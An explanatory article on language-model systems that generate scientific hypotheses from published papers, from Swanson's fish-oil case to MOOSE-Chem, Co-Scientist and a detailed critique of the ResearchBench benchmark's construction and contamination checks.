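# Generating scientific hypotheses from the literature with language models: ResearchBench and the problem of evaluation

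## What it means for a model to propose a hypothesis

Literature-based hypothesis generation uses computers to find untested scientific ideas in published papers. It began in the 1980s with searches of medical databases. Most systems now rely on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions in ordinary prose. A scientist describes a problem and the methods other people have tried, and the model returns one or many hypotheses. Judging whether they are good has proved harder than producing them. *ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this task, a fixed set of problems for comparing models, built from 1,386 papers in 12 disciplines.

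### Background, inspiration and hypothesis

A hypothesis here is a proposed answer to a research question that is untested and falsifiable. *LLM4SR* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of language models in research, lists three requirements from the philosophy of science: a hypothesis must not conflict with the observations, must reflect reality, and must cover more than the particular observations that prompted it. Computer scientists added that it must be clear and detailed enough, because they had found that language models tend to write vague hypotheses. Hypotheses are hard to judge mostly because nobody can check, when one is written, whether it reflects reality.

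The usual teaching example is backpropagation, the method by which most neural networks learn. *MOOSE-Chem* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a study of hypothesis generation in chemistry, breaks this example into parts. The research question is how to use data to adjust the parameters of a multi-layer logistic regression automatically. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. A multi-layer version feeds the outputs of one layer into the next, which makes it a simple neural network. The question and a summary of existing methods make up the *research background*, which a language model receives as its starting point.

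The difficulty in that background is that a weight in an early layer affects the final error only through all the layers after it. The chain rule of calculus deals with exactly this kind of nesting: the rate of change of a function inside a function is the product of the rates of change of the stages. In this example the chain rule is the *inspiration*, a piece of knowledge from elsewhere that combines with the background to yield something new. If w is a weight in the first layer, a that layer's output, y the network's output and E the error, then

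∂E/∂w = ∂E/∂y · ∂y/∂a · ∂a/∂w

The hypothesis is that backpropagation should improve the network's predictions. The procedure computes these products from the error backwards, so that each layer reuses what the layer after it has already computed, and then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Anyone with data and a computer can test the hypothesis by running the procedure.

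Yang and colleagues write the general pattern as h = f(b, i₁, …, iₖ), where h is the hypothesis, b the background and each i an inspiration. Backpropagation needs one inspiration, and hypotheses in chemistry usually need one to three. In one of their cases, the question is how to obtain deuterium gas (a heavy form of hydrogen) more efficiently, and the best existing methods use electricity and a catalyst. The hypothesis in the paper they analyse combines three inspirations: ruthenium as the catalyst, an electrode doped with nitrogen, and heavy water as the solution.

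A hypothesis is new only if nobody has already connected its inspiration to the background in the same way. This rules out simply looking for the papers most similar to the question. Liu and colleagues warn models in their instructions that a paper too close to the question may add no information. In practice, a paper's title and abstract stand in for the inspiration, even though a paper on the chain rule, for example, would also contain much else.

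Yang and colleagues assume that most hypotheses fit this pattern. They base this on the opinions of chemists they consulted and on cognitive science research that treats creative ideas as combinations of seemingly unrelated knowledge. They also hold that the pattern applies wherever the inspiration came from, including a paper, a chance observation or a conversation with a colleague. A claim this broad is difficult to refute, because in hindsight one can describe almost any idea as old knowledge plus something added. The assumption is useful in practice because it gives a program something definite to search for, but a program that searches only papers will miss whatever chemists noticed at the bench and never wrote up.

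Asking a current model to propose backpropagation would be a useless test, because its training data contain many explanations of backpropagation and the model would probably just repeat them. This is *contamination*, the presence of a test paper or its content in a model's training data. To limit it, researchers use papers that appeared after the model's training data end. They extract each paper's *published hypothesis*, which the literature calls the "ground truth", and use it as the reference answer. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with training data up to October 2023, on 51 chemistry and materials papers that first became public in 2024.

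### Swanson and undiscovered public knowledge

The idea of combining papers in this way is older than language models. In 1986 Don Swanson, described in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* as a mathematician and information scientist, argued that published facts can add up to a discovery that no one has made. Because scientists read within their specialties, one group of papers may show that A affects B and another that B affects C, while no author has read both. Swanson called the implied connection between A and C "undiscovered public knowledge", and the search for such connections became known as literature-based discovery.

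Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, set out two conditions. The two groups of papers must be complementary, so that together they reveal something neither reveals alone. They must also be noninteractive, meaning that neither group cites the other and other papers seldom or never cite the two together. Someone might still have had the thought privately, but Swanson and Smalheiser set that possibility aside as unknowable and looked only for evidence in print.

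Swanson's first case concerned Raynaud's disease, in which cold sends the small blood vessels of the fingers into spasm. *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later discovery tool, describes the search. Papers on Raynaud's included a few reports that patients had unusually viscous blood and red cells that did not deform easily. Swanson therefore searched the literature on blood for titles that did not mention Raynaud's, and found that dietary fish oil lowers blood viscosity and makes red cells more deformable. Here A is fish oil, B is the changes in the blood and C is Raynaud's disease, and the implied hypothesis is that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients.

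Two years later Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College reported a controlled trial with 32 patients, in which fish oil appeared to delay the spasm. Swanson took the result as support for the whole approach in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989). By 1996 Swanson and Smalheiser had seven cases, and medical researchers had corroborated several of them. These cases show that the method can work, but because its inventors picked them, they don't show how many false leads it would produce in ordinary use.

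Another of the seven shows that calling a hypothesis new or untested is partly a claim about how thoroughly someone has searched the literature. In 1988 Swanson published eleven indirect connections between migraine and magnesium deficiency, and more than a dozen research groups went on to report low magnesium in migraine patients or a benefit from supplements. But *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries* (Swanson, 2011) recounts that a physician named Vosgerau had reported in 1973 that injections of magnesium glutamate quickly ended attacks in ten patients. Other authors cited that article only twice in fifteen years. Swanson had found it and discussed it in 1988, and thought it had gone unnoticed perhaps because too little was known in 1973 about how magnesium could act on migraine.

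### Why a link is less than a hypothesis

Programs that followed Swanson's approach mostly produced pairs of terms, such as a drug and a disease. A pair leaves out most of what an experimenter needs, including the dose, the comparison, the outcome to measure and which patients might benefit. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), the fuller report of the Albany trial, gives these details for the pair "fish oil and Raynaud's". Patients took twelve capsules a day, containing 3.96 grams of one omega-3 fatty acid and 2.64 grams of another, or twelve capsules of olive oil. The physicians put the patients' hands in water at several temperatures and timed the onset of the spasm. With fish oil, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes to 46.5 after six weeks. The benefit appeared in patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs on its own, but not in those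 with the secondary form, which accompanies another disease.

A pair of terms also doesn't specify the direction of an effect, so the same pair can fit opposite hypotheses. The literature already contained some evidence that indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug, protects against Alzheimer's disease. Swanson and Smalheiser found an indirect connection suggesting that the drug might also worsen patients' cognitive symptoms.

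There are also a great many possible pairs. Swanson counted 9,284 disease terms and 32,726 substance terms in the subject headings for Medline, a large database of medical papers, and these give over 300 million combinations. Ranking them by the strength of their indirect connections can still leave a good pair far down the list. In *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, a ranking by the number of shared intermediate terms put fish oil 1,025th among the candidates for Raynaud's, and a more refined statistical measure put it 1,512th. Swanson also contributed more than a pair, since he gave a physiological argument with a direction and a mechanism, and it took a person to recognise which shared terms formed that argument.

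The pair "chain rule, multi-layer logistic regression" is not yet backpropagation, because it does not specify which derivatives to take, in what order to compute them, or what to do with the results. *SCIMON* (Wang, Downey and colleagues, 2024) criticized the whole tradition of linking concepts for leaving out the setting, constraints and motivations that scientists consider. Its system takes a description of a problem and writes an idea in a sentence. Yang and colleagues loosened the scheme further by allowing several inspirations for one hypothesis and not requiring intermediate papers to link the background to the inspiration.

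The change to free prose made the output more useful but harder to grade. When a program predicts pairs, each prediction is right or wrong, and graders can later check whether scientists confirmed it. A hypothesis written as a paragraph can be partly right. It may have the right mechanism but the wrong material, or offer a sound plan for a slightly different question.

### Why there is no answer key

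Hypotheses are hard to grade because an open research question has no answer known in advance and can have several good ones. Backpropagation, for example, is one way to adjust the weights of a network using data. One could also change the weights at random and keep the changes that reduce the error, or maintain a population of networks and breed from the best. Both alternatives work, at least on small networks, but an evaluator who accepted only backpropagation would mark them wrong. *Before the Action* (2026) argues that open-ended scientific output needs its own evaluation methods for this sort of reason, and its benchmark compares sets of hypotheses with one another.

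Even an expert reader of Swanson's argument in 1986 could not have known whether fish oil would help, because no one had run the trial. *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore classes model-generated hypotheses as candidates awaiting human verification. A reader can judge whether a candidate is plausible, clear or apparently new, but a plausible hypothesis can still fail in the laboratory.

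Judging even the plausibility of a hypothesis takes a specialist, and each specialist's expertise covers a narrow range of topics. According to Yang and colleagues, a slight change of topic can leave a chemist unable to give a reliable opinion, and chemists may be unreliable even on hypotheses in their own field. Liu and colleagues faced the same limit when they asked doctoral students to check the material in their benchmark. Each student took papers from a single field, so two students rarely read the same paper, and their agreement was hard to measure.

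Experiments would settle many of these questions, but slowly. The Albany physicians needed 32 patients and 17 weeks to test one hypothesis. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues generated 7,659 hypotheses from 51 research backgrounds, about 150 for each. As Luo and colleagues observe, testing every hypothesis this way is impractical, so most systems rely instead on a language model to judge which are valid. The exceptions they list are mostly problems where a computer can check the hypotheses, for example by running code or comparing a formula with existing data.

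Researchers therefore rely on four substitutes for an answer key. They can give a model only the background of a recent paper and score how much of the paper's published hypothesis it recovers. They can use a *model judge*, a language model told to score or compare hypotheses. This is quick, but *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) reports that such judges often favour a candidate for its position in the prompt, its length or its conventional content. They can ask scientists for ratings, as in the survey behind *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), in which scientists evaluated five model-written hypotheses about the puzzle in their own paper. Or they can wait for later results, as Swanson did with fish oil.

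## How systems derive hypotheses from papers

The designer of a hypothesis generator has to decide how to choose the papers the model reads for a given question and how often the model should revise its first draft. The simplest systems give the model no papers and rely on what it learned in training. Others search for papers to use as inspiration, follow chains of concepts through a graph, or have several copies of a model criticise one another's proposals.

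### Direct prompting

In direct prompting, the user gives a model the research background and asks for a hypothesis, usually many times to collect a range of candidates. Researchers describe this as drawing from P(h | b), the probability that the model writes hypothesis h given background b. The user can also include a few examples of past problems and their solutions. When Wang and colleagues tried this with a 2023 version of GPT-4, raters preferred the ideas written with examples in 65% of cases. The ideas were still often generic. GPT-4 tended to list routine steps such as cleaning the data, and models of that time sometimes inverted the problem, proposing a "low latency" method for a "high latency" problem.

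Direct prompting works much less often when a hypothesis needs several inspirations. In *MOOSE-Star*, Yang and Bing (2026) had a mid-sized model from early 2025 make about 60,000 attempts to generate the hypotheses of published papers. The same model judged the attempts, passing those that recovered enough of every part of the published hypothesis. The pass rate was 9.46% for hypotheses with one inspiration, 1.17% for those with two and 0.23% for those with three. A stronger model would probably pass more often, but its pass rate would also fall as inspirations were added, because a single answer has to get all of them right and the probabilities multiply together.

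### SciMON: retrieve, write, revise

SciMON (Wang et al., 2024) was an early attempt to give the language model relevant material from papers. The user supplied a few sentences about a problem and a "seed term" that the idea had to be about. The program then searched for inspirations in three places: solutions to similar problems in older papers, a graph of which methods researchers had used for which tasks, and the titles cited by the paper the problem came from. The language model wrote an idea based on the problem and the retrieved material. Using the cited titles assumes that the user already knows which papers matter.

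The program then tried to make the idea more novel. It found the 20 most similar ideas in its collection of older papers and measured how close each was to the new one using cosine similarity, a score that approaches 1 as two texts become more alike. If any scored above 0.6, the program showed them to the model and told it to propose something significantly different. It repeated this until no earlier idea scored above 0.6.

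One test problem was where to divide speech so that it can be translated while the speaker is still talking. The model's first idea was to predict pauses. After two revisions, the idea had become "Adaptive Speech Unit Boundary Detection", which added attention mechanisms and reinforcement learning. In one version of the system, raters found 55.6% of the ideas more novel after the first revision. But adding fashionable components can also make an idea less similar to earlier sentences, and Wang and colleagues often saw this.

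Yang and colleagues objected to the retrieval step, because an inspiration should be something nobody has yet connected with the problem. A search for texts similar to logistic regression would probably miss the chain rule. Their system, MOOSE-Chem, instead has a language model read through a broad collection of papers and judge which might help.

### MOOSE-Chem: one inspiration at a time

MOOSE-Chem is built on the recombination assumption, h = f(b, i₁, …, iₖ). Yang and colleagues use it to break P(h | b) into smaller steps:

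P(h | b) ≈ ∏ⱼ₌₁ᵏ P(iⱼ | b, hⱼ₋₁, I) · P(hⱼ | b, hⱼ₋₁, iⱼ)

Here I is the literature that the program searches, h₀ is empty, and hₖ is the finished hypothesis. The first factor is *retrieval*, the chance of picking the right next inspiration given the background and the hypothesis so far. The second is *composition*, the chance of correctly combining that inspiration with the background and the hypothesis so far. The product sign means that the program alternates between the two steps until it has added all k inspirations. In the deuterium example, the program might first find ruthenium and propose it as a catalyst, then find nitrogen doping and revise the electrode, then find heavy water and complete the proposal.

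The derivation makes three simplifications. First, it replaces the probability of the hypothesis with the joint probability of the hypothesis and its inspirations, which is exact only if a single set of inspirations leads to that hypothesis. Second, it assumes that the draft hⱼ₋₁ contains everything relevant from the earlier inspirations (a Markov property), so the program can ignore the steps that produced it. Third, it fixes the order of the inspirations, although three inspirations can come in six orders. Yang and colleagues think that order matters little in chemistry but more in mathematics, where a theorem may need its lemmas in sequence.

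The program carries out the formula in rounds, each with three stages.

1. **Retrieval.** The model reads the titles and abstracts of 15 papers at a time, together with the background and any current hypothesis. It names the three most promising papers and gives reasons. One pass through 300 papers leaves 60, and a second pass leaves 12.
2. **Composition.** For each selected paper, the model writes several "mutations", which are different ways of combining the paper with the background. It criticises each for validity, novelty, clarity and significance, and refines it in response. It then recombines the best features of the refined versions into one hypothesis.
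3. **Ranking.** The model scores each hypothesis from 1 to 5 on validity, novelty, significance and potential, and the program averages the scores. The top 15 go on to the next round.

Beam search keeps a fixed number of the best partial results, and here the beam size is 15. If 12 papers passed every screening and each produced one hypothesis, three unrestricted rounds would end with 12³ = 1,728 hypotheses. With the beam, the third round would produce at most 15 × 12 = 180. The default is three rounds, to match the usual maximum of three inspirations.

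The mutation stage exists because someone who knew both logistic regression and the chain rule might still need many attempts to arrive at backpropagation. When Yang and colleagues removed both the mutation loop and the repeated rounds, the average Matched Score of the best hypotheses fell from 4.0 to 2.9 out of 5.

Yang and colleagues suggest that language models may recognise useful connections nobody has published because they have already absorbed them from the literature. They point to a 2019 study in which a much simpler program learned numerical representations of words from 3.3 million materials science abstracts. Those representations could be used to identify materials for particular uses years before researchers reported those uses.

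### Are the three sub-tasks sufficient?

Yang and colleagues describe retrieval, composition and ranking as a sufficient set of sub-tasks for discovering hypotheses. If so, a system that did all three well would also do the whole task well. This holds only if the recombination assumption is true, the collection contains the inspiration, and the ranking favours correct hypotheses.

The chemists' opinions and the research on creativity, from Arthur Koestler's *The Act of Creation* (1964) onwards, are decent evidence that recombination is common. They are weaker support for the claim, in the appendix of the MOOSE-Chem paper, that finding and integrating the right knowledge is both necessary and sufficient for a valid hypothesis. The same pieces of knowledge can lead to opposite hypotheses, as with indomethacin and Alzheimer's disease.

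The 51 chemistry papers in the benchmark also can't test the assumption that a hypothesis can be derived from a background and inspirations. Chemists broke each paper into these three parts and then checked whether the background and inspirations led logically to the hypothesis. If they didn't, the instructions suggested looking for more inspirations, so almost any paper would eventually fit.

The second condition held in the experiments because the researchers added the roughly 120 papers that had served as inspirations to a collection of highly cited chemistry papers from *Nature*. A chemist with an open problem can't be sure that a collection contains the right inspirations. *MAIL* (Babaei, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later system for chemistry, doesn't use a fixed collection. Its model writes new queries in each round, sends them to three literature databases, and uses its own criticism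 of the current hypothesis to decide what to look for next. It also keeps a compressed summary of the papers it selected earlier. Searching the databases gives it access to far more of the literature, but its queries are still based on the question and the current draft, so they would probably miss an inspiration from a field with a different vocabulary.

Ranking looks like the weakest of the three. MOOSE-Chem discards hypotheses after every round, so a good idea that scores badly early on never gets its remaining inspirations. The scores come from a model told to act as a harsh reviewer, and Yang and colleagues treat them as only a preliminary sign of quality. In their test, hypotheses that used two of the true inspirations ranked only slightly higher than those that used none, landing on average 41% of the way down the ranking rather than 52%.

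*MOOSE-Copilot* (An and Yang, 2026) gives an idea of how much poor ranking affects results. The system passes a rough hypothesis from MOOSE-Chem to a second program that adds experimental detail, and lets a scientist steer both. When the system used its own ranking to choose which hypothesis to pass on, the results recovered 12.7% of the elements of the published hypothesis. The figure was 18.3% when a model that had seen the published hypothesis chose instead. Even perfect agreement with published papers would not meet the third condition, because published hypotheses can be wrong and a correct hypothesis may not have been published.

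Even if all three conditions held, the method would start too late for some discoveries, because it takes the research question as given. Many questions arise from an anomaly, such as a measurement that doesn't fit the accepted theory. The formula allows a chance observation as an inspiration, but the program accepts only titles and abstracts. A chemist could describe the anomaly in the research background, but would have to notice it first.

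Lin, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *DN-Hypo-Pipeline*, argue that systems which recombine published ideas stay within what people have already written. Their program starts from a phenomenon, describes the process that produces it, and searches for general laws from which the phenomenon would follow, rather than for papers that might help. But the laws are existing knowledge too, and one could redescribe the phenomenon as the background and the law as the inspiration. The program also takes its phenomena from published papers, so it would not detect an anomaly in unpublished data.

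Systems that analyse data come closer to filling this gap. *Nature* published one of them, Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, on 19 May 2026 (Nature Asia, 2026). According to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), Robin combines programs that search the literature with programs that analyse experimental results, and updates its hypotheses accordingly. An unexpected result can therefore shape the next hypothesis before anyone has written a paper about it.

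### MOOSE-Star: training a model for the task

MOOSE-Chem prompted an existing model, GPT-4o. Yang and Bing use the same factorisation to train a model. They argue that training a model to go directly from backgrounds to published hypotheses is intractable, because the model would have to find the inspirations implicitly. With N papers to choose from and k inspirations to find, there are about Nᵏ combinations, or 10²¹ for ten million papers and three inspirations. Finding the inspirations one after another means searching the literature k times, which gives k × N candidates, or 30 million in the same example.

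The researchers broke 108,717 papers into backgrounds, inspirations and hypotheses, with one piece of the hypothesis for each inspiration. A larger "teacher" model then attempted each sub-task many times, and the researchers trained a smaller model on the attempts that agreed with the published paper. When the teacher was given the right inspiration and had to write the corresponding piece of the hypothesis, 19% to 26% of its attempts passed, depending on how many inspirations the paper had. When it had to pick the right inspiration from 15 papers, it succeeded 24% to 28% of the time. These rates were high enough to produce plenty of good examples, whereas direct prompting on hypotheses with three inspirations had produced about two per thousand attempts.

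The decomposition helps training by providing a correct answer at every step, so a success at one step is useful even if the next one fails. It does not make one complete attempt more likely to succeed. At its success rates for hypotheses with three inspirations, the teacher would get all three retrievals and all three compositions right about 0.02% of the time if the steps were independent, compared with 0.23% for direct prompting.

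Searching ten million papers for each inspiration is still expensive, and Yang and Bing reduce the cost in three ways:

- **Bounded composition.** They also train the model on papers that merely resemble the true inspiration, so that it learns to write the right hypothesis from a near miss. If any of M similar papers will do, the search has to find one of M targets, and the expected number of tries falls from about N to N/M.
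- **Hierarchical search.** They group similar papers into clusters of at most 15, group the clusters in the same way, and continue until they have a tree with a single root. The model starts at the root and repeatedly chooses the most promising branch, going back to others if necessary. If every choice were right, six choices would be enough for ten million papers, since 15⁶ is about 11 million. This is the source of their claim that the cost grows only with the logarithm of N in the best case.
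- **Motivation.** Before searching, the model writes a short statement of what the next inspiration should provide, which steers it away from irrelevant branches.

The model needed 68 choices on average to search the test collection of 3,035 papers, or about 64 with a simple motivation. A perfect search would have taken three choices and an exhaustive one 218. The true inspiration ranked only 813th on average, though this was better than the 1,518th expected by chance.

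Training helped the small model much more with finding inspirations than with using them. Its accuracy at choosing the right paper from 15 rose from 28% to 54%, about level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. When given the right inspiration and asked to compose a hypothesis, it improved from 4.05 to 5.02 out of 12, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 7.82. Part of that gap may come from length, since GPT-5.4's answers were more than twice as long and answers score higher when they cover more of the published hypothesis. Yang and Bing think that retrieval uses associations a small model already has, whereas composing good hypotheses depends more on general scientific reasoning.

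They also compared the whole MOOSE-Star system with direct prompting on 109 papers. MOOSE-Star finished every paper within about 6,000 calls to the model. After about 9,500 attempts per paper, direct prompting had matched or beaten MOOSE-Star's hypothesis on only 38.5% of them. But a paper counted as finished when the search reached the inspirations known from the published paper, which were always in the collection. A scientist with an open question would not know when the search had found the right paper, and could end up with thousands of hypotheses to sort through.

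### Paths through a knowledge graph

Swanson's route from fish oil to Raynaud's disease was a path of two links. A knowledge graph represents concepts as points and the relations between them as lines, so that a program can follow longer paths. *SciNets* (Dubey, 2026) builds a new graph for each question. A language model turns the question into a search query, and the program retrieves at most ten papers. The model extracts the concepts and relations reported in them, merges different names for the same thing, and looks for further relations among the concepts. Then the program chooses a path between two concepts, and the model writes it up as a hypothesis.

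SciNets can take the shortest path, compare several short paths that don't overlap too much, or follow a random one. Dubey measured how much of each path the written explanation kept. If a path has six steps and the text preserves three, the "drop rate" is 0.5. Short paths were mostly preserved but gave conservative hypotheses, while longer and more varied ones often lost steps when the model put them into prose. Dubey did not assess whether the hypotheses were correct. Even a fully preserved path can mislead, because each link may hold only under the conditions of its own paper, for example in mice or at a high dose.

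SciNets also searches for papers that mention controversies and limitations, so that its hypotheses might resolve them. This is one way to work from anomalies, but only those that someone has already written about.

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses graphs to find relevant papers and leaves the model to work out the hypothesis. The system studies how AI models work internally, and it has one graph of about 13,000 studies on that subject and another of 43 million papers from 26 disciplines. It first rewrites a question in the vocabulary of each relevant field, which helps it find papers that use different terms from the original question. For example, it turns the question of whether language and reasoning are separable in a language model into one query about circuits inside the model and another about separate networks in the human brain. The system then matches papers by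 keyword, meaning and title, follows citations and other links from those matches, and ranks the results.

When Wang, Fang and colleagues removed the graph and had the system generate the same number of hypotheses, the hypotheses covered a narrower range of ideas, and the range stopped growing sooner as the system produced more. They measured range by how far apart the hypotheses lay in a numerical representation of their meaning, which captures variety but not quality. A model judge rated the full system's hypotheses as more novel, important and testable than those of Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. Both used the same underlying model, which suggests that the rest of the system contributed to the higher ratings.

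### Agents that generate, criticise and revise

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Co-Scientist, which divides the work among seven Gemini agents. A scientist writes a research goal in ordinary language, with any constraints, and a Supervisor agent assigns tasks to the other six. The Generation agent proposes hypotheses, drawing on the literature and on simulated debates in which the model argues with itself. The Reflection agent criticises them and can search the web for evidence. The Ranking agent compares them in a tournament, and the Evolution agent improves them. The Proximity agent judges how closely the hypotheses are related, and the Meta-review agent provides a high-level analysis. The results feed into the next set of proposals, and the cycle repeats for as long as the user pays for computing time.

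MOOSE-Chem requires a hypothesis to consist of a background and a fixed number of inspirations, whereas Co-Scientist can revise any part of a proposal at any time, and scientists can add ideas or redirect the work. This flexibility makes it harder to tell which step is responsible when a hypothesis turns out well or badly. Gottweis and colleagues addressed this by changing one component at a time, and found that giving the Reflection agent search tools prevented hypotheses that looked novel but were implausible. That makes sense, because a critic built on the same model as the agent that wrote the hypothesis is likely to make the same mistakes unless it can check another source.

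They also compared Co-Scientist with single models on 15 biomedical problems, using ratings from Co-Scientist's own tournament. Co-Scientist eventually had the highest ratings, and they were still rising when the test ended. But OpenAI's o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1, then among the newest reasoning models, were competitive while using much less computing time.

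## Turning published papers into test cases

Co-Scientist's ratings of its own hypotheses are weak evidence of their quality, whereas a published paper provides an outside reference. The reliability of a score against that reference depends on how well researchers split the paper into background, inspirations and hypothesis. A model can lose marks for a sensible answer if they pick the wrong inspiration, or gain marks by copying if they leave part of the answer in the background.

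### How ResearchBench extracts a test case

Liu and colleagues released the first version of ResearchBench in March 2025, and a revised version appeared in the *Findings* of the ACL conference on computational linguistics in July 2026. The benchmark's papers were published from 2024 onwards in *Nature*, *Science* and journals of a similar level. The disciplines range from physics and chemistry to law and business, with 86 to 152 papers each. Liu and colleagues chose these disciplines mainly because papers were available, and they didn't drop any discipline for fitting the recombination assumption badly.

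A language model extracts the research question, the background survey and the hypothesis from the full paper, then criticises and revises its own drafts. The survey summarises the paper's introduction and related-work section.

Finding the inspirations takes more steps, because authors rarely label them.

1. **Proposal.** The model looks for ideas that prompted the work, often after a phrase such as "motivated by", and matches each to a paper in the reference list. The program then finds that paper's abstract in an online database.
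2. **Necessary checker.** The model judges whether the hypothesis really needs each inspiration and whether any of them is redundant. If one fails, the search starts again.
3. **Sufficient checker.** The model judges whether the question, the survey and the inspirations together cover the information in the hypothesis. If they don't, it looks for more inspirations.

The third step checks only that the ingredients are present, not that anyone could work out the hypothesis from them. The method also requires every inspiration to be a cited paper. If an idea came from a chance observation, the model has to find a citation that resembles it or leave it out. Authors also write their introductions after finishing the work, so they may have found a paper they present as motivation only while writing up. A test case needs only a plausible route to the hypothesis, though, not the one its authors took,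 which makes this less of a problem.

Another drawback of extracting a hypothesis from a finished paper is that results can get mixed into it. In one astronomy example, the research question is how giant black holes and their galaxies grew over time. The extracted hypothesis is that some galaxies grew faster than their black holes, but it includes as evidence the detection of an unusually small black hole that was growing very fast, which nobody could have cited before the detection was made.

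### An example: the quasicrystal absorber

Liu and colleagues print one complete case in their appendix. It comes from a paper that proposes a film that absorbs terahertz radiation, which lies between microwaves and infrared light. The film is a grating of AlCuFe, an alloy of aluminium, copper and iron, on a layer of gold. AlCuFe is a quasicrystal, a solid whose atoms form an ordered pattern that never exactly repeats. The paper also treats it as a Dirac semimetal, one of a class of materials whose response to light can be tuned by changing the energy of their electrons.

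The extracted question is how to design a terahertz absorber that is tunable, easy to make, sensitive, and able to absorb several frequency bands. The extracted hypothesis is that an AlCuFe grating on gold would do this. The model lists three inspirations:

- a terahertz detector made from PtTe₂, another Dirac semimetal
- a grating that traps near-infrared light in two bands
- the "perfect metamaterial absorber", an engineered structure that absorbs almost all the radiation of a certain frequency.

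The three inspirations are only partly convincing. The grating is the best because it carries a design from one kind of radiation to another. The metamaterial absorber looks more like background, and the extracted survey already discusses absorbers of this type. The PtTe₂ detector could suggest using a Dirac semimetal, but not AlCuFe in particular. AlCuFe is the main material in the hypothesis, but it does not appear in the question, the survey or the notes on the three inspirations. A model would have to supply it from memory, yet the case passed the sufficient checker.

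This seems to have happened because the model chose the idea first and then looked for a citation to match. Its notes describe the PtTe₂ paper as fitting "the inspiration of leveraging Dirac semimetals". The real source may have been other absorbers made from the same alloy. *Four-band highly sensitive tunable absorber based on Al-Cu-Fe quasicrystals* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, April 2024) describes one, and *Study on a high refractive index sensitivity four-band tunable absorber* (2025) describes another. The case is incomplete either way, because AlCuFe belongs in the background if such absorbers already existed when work on the example paper began, and is a missing inspiration if they did not.

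The extracted survey also opens with "Certainly! Here's a more concise background survey without any links". This leftover from the model's reply is harmless, but it suggests that nobody edited the text before it went into the benchmark.

### The expert check

Five doctoral students checked the extraction for 62 papers. Two were chemists, and the others worked in physics, materials science and astronomy. They read each paper in full and filled in a questionnaire about whether the question and hypothesis were correct, whether each inspiration was necessary, and whether the inspirations together were sufficient. Five papers had major problems, three with the inspirations and two with the hypothesis. Another six had minor problems with the research question. That left 57 papers (91.9%) without a major problem and 51 (82.3%) without any problem.

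If the same rate held throughout the benchmark, about 110 of the 1,386 papers would have a major problem. These errors would probably lower every model's score but have little effect on which model came first. But the sample is only 62 papers, so the 95% confidence interval around 91.9% runs from about 82% to 97%, and that assumes the sample was random. Liu and colleagues describe it as random in the main text, but according to their appendix, each student selected papers from their own area. Students may have picked papers with especially clear arguments, which would also be easier for a model to split correctly.

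The students covered four fields, which account for 447 papers, about a third of the benchmark. Nobody checked the other eight disciplines, which include law and mathematics, where it is less obvious what counts as a hypothesis or an inspiration. Few of the 62 papers had a second reader.

The students were also judging the model's finished answer. The absorber's inspirations look reasonable beside its hypothesis, and the questionnaire asked only whether they were sufficient for the "coarse-grained" hypothesis, so a reader could well have accepted them. A harder test would have had students list the inspirations themselves and then compared their lists with the model's. The questionnaire also didn't ask about the background survey, so the 91.9% does not cover it.

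### Contamination

Besides using recent papers, Liu and colleagues limited contamination by choosing the earliest available version of each commercial model. The table gives the dates for 11 of the 12 models they tested. Its last column shows how much each model's ranking score changed when they repeated the test on papers published after July 2024. The ranking score is the share of pairs in which the model preferred the published hypothesis to a generated one regardless of their order.

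| Model | Training data end | Released | Change in ranking figure (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | May 2024 | +8.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | October 2023 | July 2024 | +1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | July 2024 | +4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | July 2024 | +5.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | June 2024 | +1.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | June 2024 | December 2024 | +7.6 |
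| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | June 2024 | December 2024 | +7.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | July 2024 | October 2024 | +7.8 |
| Qwen Turbo | not stated | November 2024 | +7.8 |
| Qwen Plus | not stated | November 2024 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | not stated | December 2024 | −4.1 |

At least four of these models could have read papers from early 2024. Liu and colleagues' first version only listed the dates, and they added the repeat test later. If the models had been remembering papers, their scores should have dropped on the newer ones. Every model's score changed by less than one percentage point on finding inspirations, and by at most 1.4 points on composing hypotheses. This is good evidence that contamination had little effect on those two tasks, at least for the models with known dates.

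The ranking figures changed much more. GPT-4o rose from 27.0% to 35.0%, and four other models rose by nearly eight points. These differences are not minor, though Liu and colleagues call them that and attribute them to normal sample variance. Most are in the opposite direction from what contamination would produce. DeepSeek-V3's fall from 76.4% to 72.4% is consistent with contamination, but it is smaller than several of the unexplained rises.

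The original ranking figures probably came from a small sample. Every model's figure except DeepSeek-V3's corresponds to a whole number of pairs out of 600, while the full benchmark has 20,790 pairs. Six hundred pairs would come from only 40 papers. A sample that small could easily differ from the papers published after July 2024, so the repeat test is weak evidence about contamination in ranking.

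Publication dates can also be misleading, because a journal article from August 2024 may have been online as a preprint a year earlier, especially in physics, mathematics or astronomy. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by using the date each of their chemistry papers first became public.

### Newer models and the cost of renewal

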